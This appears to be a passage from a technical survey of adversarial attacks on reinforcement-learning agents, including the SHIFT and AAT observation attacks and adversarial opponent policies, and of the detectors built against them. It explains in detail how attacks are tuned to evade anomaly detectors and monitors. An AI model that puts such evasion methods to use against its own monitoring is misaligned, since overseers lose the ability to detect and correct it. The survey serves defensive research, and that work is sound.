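Rani and Franceschetti's agent has no model of its environment. It has only a learned estimate, Q̂(x,u), of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action u in state x. According to the Bellman equation, a correct estimate equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The agent checks this every time it takes the action:

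$$d(x,u) = \hat Q(x,u) - r - \gamma \hat V(x')$$

Here r is the reward, x′ is the next state, and V̂(x′) is the highest value of Q̂ in that state. The detector averages d over all visits to the same state and action, which cancels out random variation. It discards averages based on too few visits and compares the largest remaining average with a threshold.

Without an attack, whatever is left in the average comes from errors in the agent's own estimates. If no value of Q̂ is off by more than e, the average can't exceed (1 + γ)e in the long run, so this is the threshold. Under attack, the next states follow the attacker's learned probabilities p̂ instead of the true probabilities p. This shifts each average by

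$$\sum_{x'}\big(p(x')-\hat p(x')\big)\big(r(x')+\gamma V^*(x')\big)$$

where V* is the true value. Let Φ be the smallest size of this shift over all states and actions. The agent's own errors can hide at most (1 + γ)e of it, so the average is at least Φ − (1 + γ)e. The detector is certain to raise the alarm in the long run if this is above the threshold, which means that

$$\Phi > 2(1+\gamma)\,e$$

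Rani and Franceschetti call this the information-advantage condition, because it requires the agent's errors to be small compared with the attacker's. When it holds, the probability that the detector catches the attack and raises no false alarm approaches 1 as the run gets longer. For example, if γ = 0.4 and e = 0.1, the threshold is 0.14 and Φ must exceed 0.28. An attacker with Φ = 0.5 pushes the average to at least 0.36.

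The guarantee also covers attackers who strike only some of the time. If they falsify a fraction ν of the steps, the shift shrinks in proportion and the condition becomes

$$\nu\,\Phi > 2(1+\gamma)\,e$$

In the same example, the agent is guaranteed to catch the attacker only if ν is above 56%. An attacker who attacks every other step might still be caught, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't limit how long detection takes. The averages settle only after many visits to each state and action, and a real attacker may need far less time to cause a disaster.

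### Where the two theories meet

The two results agree about an attacker with perfect knowledge. If p̂ equals p, the KL divergence and Φ are both zero, and the Bellman check cannot detect the attack. But the Bellman check can miss attacks even when the KL divergence is large, because it detects only changes that affect the value of the next state.

Rani and Franceschetti's own test environment, a random walk over 11 positions from −5 to 5, provides an example. The reward is highest in the middle and equal at equal distances on either side. Suppose the attacker invents each new position by applying the true rules to the last position reported, then reverses its sign half the time. A position and its mirror image have the same reward and the same true value, so the shift is zero and the averages stay within the threshold in the long run. But the agent would appear to jump across the middle,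 for example from 3 to −3 in a single step, and a model like Haider and colleagues' would probably detect this immediately because the true rules don't allow it.

The paper's impossibility results are narrower than the KL limit, although its title refers to fundamental limits. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the information-advantage condition is both necessary and sufficient, but only for their own algorithm's guarantee. The condition uses the smallest shift because the guarantee must hold for every policy, including one that visits only the states and actions the attacker has modelled best. An agent that explores more widely may catch attackers who don't meet the condition.

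They also state that, for any detection algorithm, the agent's training time must grow at least in proportion to the time the attacker has spent learning. After t observations, the attacker's errors have shrunk to around 1/√t. They then use the information-advantage condition to conclude that the agent's errors must shrink at the same rate, which takes a number of training steps proportional to t. That condition is specific to the Bellman detector, so the proof doesn't rule out a different kind of detector that learns faster.

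For the Bellman detector itself, they put the required training time in proportion to

$$\frac{t\,(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

The fraction multiplies t by about 9 at γ = 0.4, the discount factor in their experiment, but by about 4 million at γ = 0.99. This is a worst-case rate, and agents often learn faster in practice, but it suggests that the method could become very slow for tasks in which distant rewards matter.

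The simulations supported the predicted proportion. Rani and Franceschetti varied the training time of both sides and ran 1,000 trials for each combination. A nearly straight line separated the combinations in which the agent usually detected the attack from those in which it usually failed. With 11 positions and three actions, the agent had only 33 averages to track. Robots such as HalfCheetah have continuous observations and almost never return to exactly the same state, so the agent would have almost no repeated visits to average. Rani and Franceschetti leave the extension to such tasks, using neural networks, to future work.

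## Attacks that generate realistic false observations

A perfect illusory attack needs the exact rules of motion, which are hard to write down for the view from a car's camera. SHIFT, an attack on image-based agents that Xiaolin Sun and colleagues published in November 2025, learns from examples instead. It uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, to create false images that look real and follow plausibly from earlier ones. In the team's tests, a detector that caught 95% to 98% of ordinary diffusion images caught only 3% to 5% of SHIFT's. The team did not report false positive rates or test SHIFT against SO-INRD or the GRU-based robot detector.

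### Defences that remove noise

By 2025, two defences coped well with attacks that add faint noise to a screen. DMBP uses a diffusion model to estimate the true observation from the agent's recent observations, and the agent acts on the estimate. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) introduced DP-DQN, which uses a diffusion model to produce a set of possible true states and trains its policy to take a pessimistic view of them. Sun and Zheng also worked on SHIFT, which attacks DP-DQN.

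Under PGD with a budget of 1/255, a PPO agent lost at Pong by 21 points, the maximum. With DMBP, it won by 20.8 on average. According to Sun and colleagues, such results occur because noise changes the pixels without changing what the picture means. In AirSim, a driving simulator, PGD with a budget of 15/255 covers the view with visible noise but does not move the pedestrians in it. A diffusion model trained on clean pictures can remove most of the noise.

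An attacker can also make simple changes to the whole image, such as adjusting its brightness and contrast, or blurring, rotating or shifting it. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argued that harmful changes are common and that an attacker can find them without access to the victim's network. The published tests of SO-INRD, which Korkmaz designed with Brown-Cohen in the same year, did not include these attacks.

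Sun and colleagues ran these attacks on an ordinary DQN agent, SA-DQN (an agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' robust method) and an agent with DMBP. The table gives their average scores.

| Change to the screen | Pong, DQN | Pong, SA-DQN | Pong, DMBP | Freeway, DQN | Freeway, SA-DQN | Freeway, DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
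| Rotation by 1° | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Small shift | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

DMBP did best in every row. The ordinary agent beat SA-DQN in only two of these eight tests, both in Freeway, although Korkmaz had also reported that ordinary training produces more robust policies than adversarial training. Before testing DMBP on a 3° rotation and a larger shift in Pong, Sun and colleagues trained its diffusion model on rotated and shifted screens. DMBP then scored 20 on the rotation and 18.8 on the shift.

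### How SHIFT draws a false screen

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. To create a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. SHIFT's model learns from clean play, with the four previous screens and the agent's actions as context, so it can draw what might come next in the game. One time in ten, training leaves out the context, which teaches the same network to draw a plausible screen without it. During an attack, SHIFT blends the two noise predictions:

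$$\epsilon_i = \Gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(\tilde s^{\,i}, i, \tau) + (1-\Gamma)\,\epsilon_\theta(\tilde s^{\,i}, i)$$

Here s̃ⁱ is the unfinished picture with i steps left, τ is the history, and Γ is the weight on the prediction that uses the history. The attack takes five steps, over which Γ rises from 0.3 to 0.8.

Without further guidance, the model would draw something close to the true next screen, which would do no harm. At each step, SHIFT therefore changes the picture slightly to lower

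$$Q^\pi\big(s,\, \pi(\tilde s)\big)$$

This is the future reward that the victim's value function predicts if the agent is really in state s but takes the action it would choose on the false screen s̃. For example, if the ball in Pong is falling and "up" is the worst move, the guidance favours a picture that would make the agent choose "up", such as one that shows the ball higher than it is.

Sun and colleagues prove that this guidance can be combined with the history. Their proof uses the logarithm of Q, which is undefined when Q is negative, as it may be for an agent that expects to lose at Pong. Their published algorithm uses Q itself instead of its logarithm.

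The guidance can make the picture less realistic, so SHIFT also uses an autoencoder trained only on clean screens, which rebuilds unfamiliar ones less accurately. After each change, SHIFT adjusts the picture to reduce the rebuilding error:

$$\|\tilde s - \mathrm{AE}(\tilde s)\|_2$$

SHIFT's diffusion model needs no retraining for a new victim, so Sun and colleagues call the attack "policy-agnostic". But while it runs, the attack still uses the victim's policy and value function, and it needs the true state at every step. Sun and colleagues also chose the guidance strength separately for each environment, and sometimes for different defences.

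SHIFT takes about 0.2 seconds to draw a screen, ten times as long as PGD. Sun and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time attacks, but an Atari agent at its usual speed makes three decisions in that time.

### True history or imagined history

SHIFT has two versions, which use different histories. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so its false screens resemble the real ones apart from a harmful change. For example, when a car approaches a crossing, SHIFT-O can erase the pedestrian and leave the rest of the street unchanged. In Freeway, where the agent must cross a busy road, SHIFT-O can add a car that makes the agent wait for no reason.

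SHIFT-I generates each false screen from the screens the agent has already received, including earlier false ones. Over time, the false screens form a run that is consistent with itself but differs from the real one. For example, they may show the car past the crossing when the real car has not yet reached it.

SHIFT-I leaves the agent's last action out of the history, so the diffusion model can generate a wider range of misleading screens. A screen may then show the result of an action that the agent did not take. Visual foresight and Haider and colleagues' dynamics model predict the next observation from the agent's actual action, so they might detect the mismatch.

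Both versions can limit their harmful changes to important moments, as strategically timed attacks do. With an attack frequency of 25%, SHIFT-O shows the agent the true screen on the other 75% of steps. Showing true screens would break SHIFT-I's imaginary run, so on those steps it still generates false screens but doesn't steer them towards harm. For SHIFT-I, an attack frequency of 25% therefore means that 25% of screens are steered, but nearly all of them are false.

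### Does SHIFT cut rewards by more than half?

Sun and colleagues report that SHIFT breaks all known defences and lowers the agent's reward by more than 50% in various environments. The next table gives the average scores of agents protected by the two diffusion-based defences. The "no attack" column is for an undefended DQN agent, because the main results don't include the defended agents' scores without an attack.

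| Environment | No attack | Defence | SHIFT-O, 100% | SHIFT-O, 25% | SHIFT-I, 100% | SHIFT-I, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | DP-DQN | −20.6 | −9.2 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Pong | 21.0 | DMBP | −14.0 | −9.8 | −20.6 | −20.2 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | DP-DQN | 21.8 | 28.0 | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | DMBP | 22.0 | 31.0 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
| Doom | 75.4 | DP-DQN | −116.4 | 64.0 | −303.0 | −252.0 |
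| Doom | 75.4 | DMBP | −184.8 | 65.4 | −302.0 | −256.2 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | DP-DQN | 18.8 | 17.8 | 4.8 | 10.5 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | DMBP | 20.8 | 22.8 | 6.2 | 9.4 |

The main results contain 96 average scores under attack, including those for the undefended agent and three other defences. In 26 of them, the agent lost less than 50% of its reward. Of these, 16 are in Freeway, five in Doom and five in AirSim. Some of these losses were just under 50%, but with DMBP, SHIFT-O at 25% reduced the agent's reward by only 9% in Freeway and 13% in Doom. In two other Atari games, BankHeist and RoadRunner, every loss was above 50%.

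SHIFT-O at a nominal frequency of 25% accounts for 15 of the 26 shortfalls. SHIFT-I did much better at the same frequency, but it also falsified many more screens. In Freeway, SHIFT-I did more damage to both diffusion-based defences at 25% than at 100%, which suggests that the imaginary run causes much of the harm.

### The autoencoder that guided the attack also scored it

Sun and colleagues compared SHIFT with older attacks on a DP-DQN agent in Freeway. MinBest is a multi-step attack that lowers the victim's score for its best action, and PA-AD-TC is a version of PA-AD that links perturbations over time. "Error" is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. "Movement" is how far the brightness in a screen has shifted since the previous screen, measured by Wasserstein-1 distance in thousandths. The last column shows whether two detectors based on this movement raised an alarm; the two always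 agreed.

| Attack | Score | Actions changed | Error | Movement | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 | 0.81 | No |
| MinBest, 1/255 | 30.2 | 3.7% | 3.45 | 0.88 | Yes |
| PA-AD, 1/255 | 30.8 | 6.5% | 3.47 | 0.82 | No |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 | 1.63 | Yes |
| MinBest, 15/255 | 29.4 | 7.3% | 5.35 | 1.75 | Yes |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 6.06 | 1.34 | Yes |
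| PA-AD-TC, 15/255 | 28.5 | 9.2% | 6.01 | 1.63 | Yes |
| Rotation by 1° | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 | 0.80 | No |
| Small shift | 26.8 | 22.1% | 9.32 | 0.80 | No |
| SHIFT-O, 100% | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 | 0.89 | No |
| SHIFT-I, 100% | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 | 0.84 | No |

SHIFT did the most damage, although rotation changed more of the agent's actions than SHIFT-O did. The wrong actions that SHIFT-O caused must have come at worse moments or been worse choices.

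SHIFT also had by far the lowest errors, but they were measured by the same autoencoder that guided the attack. SHIFT adjusts each picture to reduce this error, and none of the other attacks does. Sun and colleagues' comparison shows that the error is much higher without the guidance. They take the low errors as evidence that SHIFT's screens are the most realistic. The low errors show that the guidance worked, but they are weak evidence of how SHIFT would do against a detector it had not optimised against.

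The errors may even be too low. Sun and colleagues don't report the error for clean screens, but the three attacks with a budget of 1/255 give a clue. On a screen of 84 by 84 pixels with values from 0 to 1, such an attack can move the picture by at most

$$\sqrt{84\times 84}\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx 0.33$$

in Euclidean distance. Unless the autoencoder magnifies small changes, the rebuilding error can rise by no more than twice that. The three attacks had almost identical errors of 3.45 to 3.47, so clean screens probably have an error of around 3. SHIFT's error of about 1 would then be suspiciously low, and a detector that flagged unusually low errors as well as high ones might catch it easily. The ε-illusory attack on HalfCheetah may have had the same weakness.

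### The three detectors that faced SHIFT

Sun and colleagues ran three detectors, none of which was part of SHIFT's objective. The two movement detectors learn how much clean screens usually change from one step to the next. The first takes the median change and the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. It raises the alarm when three steps in a row exceed

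$$\text{median} + 5 \times \text{median absolute deviation}$$

The second is a CUSUM test on the same distance, with an allowance of 1.5 and a limit of 3. Sun and colleagues report each attack only as "detected" or "undetected", so there are no detection rates to compare. They also don't give a false positive rate for either detector, and they tested both only in Freeway.

The two detectors caught all four attacks with a budget of 15/255 and missed both versions of SHIFT. But they also missed the rotated and shifted screens, which had higher reconstruction errors than any of the noise attacks. If every screen is rotated by the same amount, the picture changes about as much from step to step as it would without an attack. Evading these detectors is therefore a low standard for an attack. They did catch MinBest at 1/255, although its average change between steps was slightly smaller than SHIFT-O's,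 so detection may depend on a few brief peaks in that change.

A movement detector might do better against SHIFT-O at 25%, because switching between true and false screens can make cars or pedestrians appear and vanish. But a vanishing object might be too small to change the detector's distance measure much, since that measure covers the whole screen. Sun and colleagues ran the detectors only on the 100% versions.

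The third detector, DIRE, is a 2023 method for recognising images made by diffusion models. It adds noise to an image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and measures how much the result differs from the original. A diffusion model usually restores its own images more accurately than real ones, so a small difference suggests that an image was generated. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on these differences, using clean screens and screens that a diffusion model generated without an attack. The table gives the share of screens that the classifier flagged.

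| Game | Ordinary diffusion screens | SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97.63% | 3.19% | 3.56% |
| Freeway | 95.46% | 4.15% | 4.72% |

Training the classifier on one kind of false screen did not prepare it for another, even though diffusion models generated both. Sun and colleagues suggest that steering moves SHIFT's screens away from what the diffusion model would draw by itself, so the model restores them, like real screens, less accurately than screens it draws unsteered. They didn't test a classifier trained on SHIFT's own screens, which would be the obvious next step for a defender.

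The low rates are hard to judge without knowing how many clean screens DIRE flags. At the usual Atari speed, a rate of 3.19% means about 29 alarms a minute. The alarms would be useless if clean play produced just as many, but if it produced only one a minute, the attack would be obvious within a minute.

DIRE may also work better against SHIFT-I at 25%, because the diffusion model generates three-quarters of the screens in that version without steering. If those screens resemble the ordinary diffusion screens in the test, DIRE should flag most of them. An attacker could avoid this by steering more often, but could then no longer save the harmful changes for important moments.

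SO-INRD and Xiong and colleagues' robot detector have not been tested against SHIFT, so their performance against it can only be guessed. SO-INRD might miss SHIFT's screens if they are close enough to genuine ones to have ordinary curvature, although steering them with the victim's value function could leave a trace. The robot detector may catch some screens that pass SHIFT's autoencoder check, because it takes earlier observations into account while the autoencoder checks one screen at a time. AD3 could have trouble detecting SHIFT-I because an agent that responds sensibly to an imaginary game may make its moves in the usual order.

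### Changed meaning, consistent history and closeness to the truth

Sun and colleagues propose that an attacker must trade off three goals, which are changing the meaning of a screen, keeping it consistent with the agent's earlier observations and keeping it close to the true screen. They argue that existing attacks achieve at most two of these. Faint noise and small rotations are consistent and close to the true screen, but they don't change its meaning. A pedestrian in the road, for example, stays visible. SHIFT-O removes the pedestrian and leaves the rest of the view accurate, but the sudden disappearance may not fit what the agent saw a moment ago. SHIFT-I changes the meaning and stays consistent with earlier observations, but drifts away from the true screen.

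They did not prove that this trade-off is unavoidable, and they describe finding an attack that does better on all three as an open problem. Their definitions seem to allow one. For example, an attacker could move the ball in Pong slightly further from its true position on each screen. Every screen would be possible in the game, the ball's path could look natural, and each image would be almost identical to the real one. A shift of a few pixels may be enough to make the paddle miss. Such an attack could also be hard to detect, since Haider and colleagues' model performed close to chance when detecting a slowly drifting sensor in CartPole.

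How close a false observation is to the true one matters only if the agent can compare them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that one trusted observation before the harm is done would be enough to expose SHIFT-I. A second camera that the attacker doesn't control could provide one. The same camera could reveal SHIFT-O's missing pedestrian, but only if the system compares the right details. On a standard similarity measure where 1 means identical, SHIFT-O's screens in Freeway scored 0.999 against the true ones and SHIFT-I's scored 0.990. Most of the screen is road, so a car in the wrong place barely changes the score for the whole picture.

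SHIFT's standard for consistency is also lower than that of illusory attacks. Sun and colleagues count a screen as consistent if it has any chance above zero of following the agent's earlier observations. An illusory attack must also keep observations as frequent as usual. Under SHIFT's standard, an attacker could make cars appear five times as often as usual, which an agent could notice by counting them. Sun and colleagues approximate consistency by the movement between screens, which would not reveal the extra cars either. However, they note that existing illusory attacks don't scale to images.

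### A temporal attack against two image detectors

AAT, the transformer-based attack that He and colleagues published in February 2026, adds faint noise instead of drawing a new screen. They trained it on 40,000 recorded runs in which FGSM, three other older attacks or random noise had disturbed the victim. The transformer looks back over windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps and learns which perturbations worked best. It scores each one by its advantage A, which is how much more damage it did than the average for that situation. The formula

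$$\tilde A = \frac{A}{1+\lambda |A|}$$

keeps the score between −1/λ and 1/λ, so a few exaggerated estimates can't dominate. Once trained, AAT needs about 1.6 milliseconds per perturbation in Pong, less than a hundredth of the time that SHIFT needs for a screen.

He et al. tested two detectors from image classification on 1,000 attacked observations per attack in Pong, Seaquest and Qbert. EPS-AD (2023) computes a score for an image under many levels of added noise and compares it with the scores of natural images. Layer Regression, or LR (2025), relies on attacks disturbing some layers of a network more than others. The table gives the share of attacked observations that each detector flagged, for EPS-AD in all three games and for LR in Pong.

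| Attack | EPS-AD, Pong | EPS-AD, Seaquest | EPS-AD, Qbert | LR, Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83% | 87% | 79% | 77% |
| Skip | 74% | 65% | 67% | 54% |
| Strategically timed | 69% | 74% | 73% | 68% |
| EDGE | 63% | 64% | 61% | 71% |
| PA-AD | 52% | 66% | 59% | 64% |
| TSGE | 53% | 57% | 48% | 39% |
| AdvRL-GAN | 43% | 65% | 56% | 34% |
| PIA | 44% | 49% | 44% | 41% |
| AAT | 45% | 43% | 47% | 35% |

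LR flagged 39% of AAT's observations in Seaquest and 42% in Qbert. Both detectors caught roughly half as many AAT attacks as FGSM attacks. In a separate Pong test with full access to a DQN agent, FGSM, PA-AD and AAT all reduced the agent's average score to below −20, so the difference in detection isn't simply due to how much harm the attacks did.

AAT did not optimise against either detector. Its training objective is

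$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(\pi(s+\delta)-a)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|_2\big]$$

where a is the action that the attacker wants and δ is the perturbation. The second term keeps the perturbation small, which may make it harder to detect, but the objective includes no detector score. An adaptive version could be harder still to catch.

AAT was also not clearly the stealthiest attack in the test. In Pong, both detectors had slightly lower detection rates for AdvRL-GAN, which uses a different kind of image generator to create its perturbations. EPS-AD also had slightly lower rates in Pong and Qbert for PIA, which penalises observations that depart from normal transitions. With 1,000 observations per attack, gaps of one or two percentage points could easily be chance.

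He and colleagues don't report false positive rates either. A 45% detection rate would expose most attacks within a few steps if EPS-AD flags 1% of clean screens, but would be hardly better than guessing if it flags 40%.

They also tried to repair the attacked screens with MimicDiffusion, a diffusion-based method from image classification. In Pong, agents given the repaired screens won by an average of 19 points under FGSM, 14 under PA-AD and less than 6 under AAT. This suggests that an attack can get past some diffusion-based repairs without changing the meaning of a screen. However, DMBP might have removed more of AAT's noise because, unlike MimicDiffusion, it uses the game's history.

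EPS-AD and LR both evaluate observations one at a time, so the test can't show whether linking perturbations over time makes an attack harder to detect. It could make detection easier, because noise that follows a pattern from one step to the next gives a detector with memory more evidence.

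## Detecting hostile agents in shared environments

SHIFT and AAT both falsify what the victim agent sees. An adversarial policy leaves the observations accurate and harms the victim through another agent's behaviour. For example, a driver can swerve in front of an automated car without access to its camera. A detector therefore has to determine whether the other agent is behaving normally. Researchers have built such detectors for opponents and for teammates, but they have tested only the teammate detectors against attackers who knew how the detectors worked.

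### Adversarial policies

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this kind of attack in games between pairs of simulated robots. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a second humanoid tries to block it. Earlier work had trained the victims against old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues kept the victim's policy fixed and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, using only the result of each game as the reward. As with SA-RL, the attacker needs many games against the victim but no access to its network.

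The new blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. It lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact. To check that the runner was reacting to what it saw, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed value. This "masked" runner won 99% of games against the new blocker, but it did worse against the ordinary one, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

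Opponents that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass, so strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the result.

Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activity in the victim's network during games against one ordinary opponent. Adversaries produced the least likely activity under this model, which suggests that an anomaly detector could catch them. However, the activity was only slightly more likely against random opponents and, in a sumo game between humanoids, against two ordinary opponents that the model had not been fitted to. A detector based on this signal might therefore raise false alarms about any unfamiliar opponent.

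Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first. It also behaved differently, lying on the ground to trip the runner. A detector trained to recognise the first adversary would have had no examples of this behaviour.

### Recognising an opponent from its behaviour over time

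In *Know Your Enemy*, Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion (2023) trained classifiers to tell Gleave and colleagues' adversaries from ordinary opponents. They used a single game, Kick and Defend, in which the victim takes a penalty kick and the opponent defends the goal. The classifiers received either the victim's 384-number observation or the activations of 128 units in the victim's network.

The best classifier reached about 71% accuracy when given a single time step. A single step may not contain enough information, since an ordinary goalkeeper can also end up on the ground. An LSTM given whole episodes reached about 98% accuracy on the test set with either input.

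By the end of an episode, it is too late for the kicker to respond. Caulfield Curley and colleagues therefore also ran the LSTM after every step, where it gave a score from 0 (adversary) to 1 (ordinary opponent). They averaged the last 35 scores and flagged the opponent as an adversary if the average was below 0.05, as ordinary if it was above 0.8, and as unsure otherwise.

| Input | Opponent | Correct | Wrong | Unsure |
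|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Adversarial | 90.4% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Observations | Ordinary | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Activations | Adversarial | 92.4% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Activations | Ordinary | 95.3% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

With observations as input, the true positive rate was thus about 90% with no false positives. The paper doesn't specify whether the percentages are of episodes or time steps. When the victim responded to an alarm by masking the goalkeeper's position, its average win rate against the adversaries rose from 55.3% to 72.1% with observations as the detector's input, and to 72.5% with activations.

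The live test paired three victims with the three adversaries that Gleave and colleagues had published. Each adversary had trained against only one of these victims, so most pairings were new to the adversary. But Caulfield Curley and colleagues don't report keeping any opponent out of the classifier's training data. The 98% figure therefore shows that the LSTM could recognise opponents in new games, but is little evidence that it could recognise new opponents. Caulfield Curley and colleagues mention a stronger attack that Xian Wu and colleagues published in 2021, but did not test it. For future work, they suggest penalising an adversary during training whenever the classifier can recognise it, which would make the attack adaptive.

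### Teammates that predict one another's actions

Cooperating agents have an advantage over an agent that meets a stranger, because they can record how each teammate normally behaves. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used such records to detect when an attacker has taken over one member of the team. The attacker may control that agent's actions or falsify its observations. The agent's teammates can detect both attacks in the same way, because they only need to see what it does.

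Each agent has a GRU for every teammate, which uses the agent's own observations to predict the probability p of each action that the teammate could take next. The detector compares the probability of the actual action with that of the likeliest one, then averages over the last w steps:

$$z_t=\log\frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)},\qquad c_t=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t} z_l,\qquad \text{alarm when } c_t<\beta$$

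Suppose an agent expects its teammate to go left with 60% probability, right with 30% and up with 10%. The score z is 0 if the teammate goes left, −0.69 if it goes right and −1.79 if it goes up. If all actions are equally likely, every choice scores 0, so the detector doesn't penalise a teammate for being hard to predict.

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in two battles from the video game StarCraft II, a game of tag in which three agents chase a fourth, and a foraging task in which five agents collect food on a grid. They counted an attack as detected if any teammate raised the alarm. When a policy trained to minimise the team's reward controlled the victim's actions, the area under the ROC curve was 1.00 in both battles and 0.98 in the other two tasks. An attack on the victim's observations was also easy to detect in the battles, but the area was 0.96 in tag and 0.87 in foraging.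 In the larger battle, which can last 150 steps, detection took fewer than ten steps on average at a false positive rate close to zero.

### What the informed attacker gave up

Kazari and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the predicted probabilities and every alarm threshold. The attacker tries to minimise the team's reward R while keeping the expected value of c above β for every teammate. They approximated this as a reinforcement learning problem with the reward

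$$r_t=-R_t+\sum_i\lambda_i\,z_t^{\,i}$$

where i stands for each teammate watching the victim. A larger λ makes the attacker more cautious. Since the condition limits only the expected score, some attacked episodes can still set off the alarm.

In three of the four environments, attacks that were harder to detect did less damage. The exception was the foraging task, where the adaptive attack did as much damage as the action attack, but the detector caught only about 20% of attacked episodes. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the teammates' observations may have too little in common for them to predict one another well, or that the task may depend on such precise cooperation that a small change in behaviour is enough to ruin it.

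Kazari and colleagues prove that the best solution to their approximate problem does at least as much damage as any attack that meets the original condition. In principle, this gives the defender an upper limit on the damage. But reinforcement learning may not find the best solution, so the damage they measured could be below that limit.

A hostile agent does face a constraint that an attacker who falsifies observations can avoid. An illusory attack can do harm without changing the statistics of what the victim sees, because the victim no longer sees the true state. A hostile teammate has to change what really happens. Let ρ be the distribution of complete normal runs, including the true states and all the agents' actions, and ρ′ the distribution under attack. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality,

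$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho'}[R]\big|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho')}$$

where R is now the team's total reward over a run and B is the gap between the highest and lowest possible totals. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, the attack can cost the team at most 7% of B. An attacker would therefore have little room to hide from a detector that could see everything. Real teammates see only part of the environment, and the attacker can choose actions that look normal from where they stand. This fits the first of the two explanations for the foraging result.

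### Continuous actions

Many robots choose from a continuous range of forces instead of a short list of moves. For these, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of probabilities with a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions. The network predicts its mean μ and covariance Σ, and the score becomes

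$$z_t=-\tfrac12\,(a_t-\mu_t)^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}(a_t-\mu_t)$$

If the prediction is right and an action consists of d numbers, z always has mean −d/2 and variance d/2, even though the predicted action changes from step to step. The detector can therefore use CUSUM, the running total described earlier, to look for a lasting shift in the mean:

$$C^-_t=\max\Big(0,\;C^-_{t-1}+\frac{-d/2-z_t}{\sqrt{d/2}}-k\Big)$$

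For a walking robot with d = 4, normal scores have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. With k = 0.5, an action that scores −6 adds 2.33 to the total. A second total, C⁺, does the same for scores that are too high. It can flag an agent that always takes the most predictable action, which the 2023 detector never does.

The tests used four simulated tasks. In Multiwalker, five robots carry a package, and in Pistonball, ten pistons roll a ball across the screen. Tag and World Comm are chasing games. Apart from the action attack, Kazari and colleagues tried random actions, a gradient attack that slightly alters each action, and two adaptive attacks that subtract a penalty for unusual scores:

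$$r_t=-\Big(R_t+\lambda\sum_i\big|z^{\,i}_t+\tfrac d2\big|\Big)$$

The table gives the team's average reward, with the area under the ROC curve in brackets. The cautious version of the adaptive attack has the larger λ.

| Attack | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.7 | 101.8 | 37.6 | 228.6 |
| Action | −107.6 (0.996) | 64.9 (0.993) | 26.7 (0.995) | 83.1 (0.999) |
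| Adaptive | −96.9 (0.929) | 65.1 (0.988) | 27.8 (0.992) | 95.5 (0.907) |
| Adaptive, cautious | −89.6 (0.954) | 69.2 (0.968) | 30.1 (0.912) | 139.3 (0.876) |
| Random | −75.6 (0.995) | 68.1 (0.843) | 30.4 (0.677) | 202.1 (0.997) |
| Gradient | −42.7 (0.674) | 90.4 (0.653) | 34.7 (0.884) | 215.1 (0.581) |

The cautious attacker did 12% to 39% less damage than the action attack. Its caution lowered the detector's area under the curve by 0.03 to 0.12, so the detector still separated most attacked episodes from clean ones.

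Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can evade detection even partly. The random attack doesn't fit that conclusion well. In World Comm, it reduced the team's reward by 19%, almost as much as the cautious adaptive attack did, but the detector's area under the curve was only 0.677. In Tag, it did slightly more damage than the cautious attack and was harder to detect.

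These results also suggest that the adaptive attacks were weak. An attacker who knows the detector could have chosen random actions in Tag. In Multiwalker, the cautious attack did less damage than the other adaptive attack and was easier to detect. Part of the problem may be the penalty, which applies to every departure from the mean score even though normal scores also vary around it. The alarm depends on the running totals, so a penalty on those totals would match it more closely.

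Kazari and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for anything unusual in each agent's own observations. Against the action attack, the area under its curve was 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag. Against the other attacks it was between 0.50 and 0.55, close to chance. They had to adapt the method, which was designed for discrete actions, so it might do better on tasks with discrete actions. Even so, it did much worse than the detector that monitors actions.

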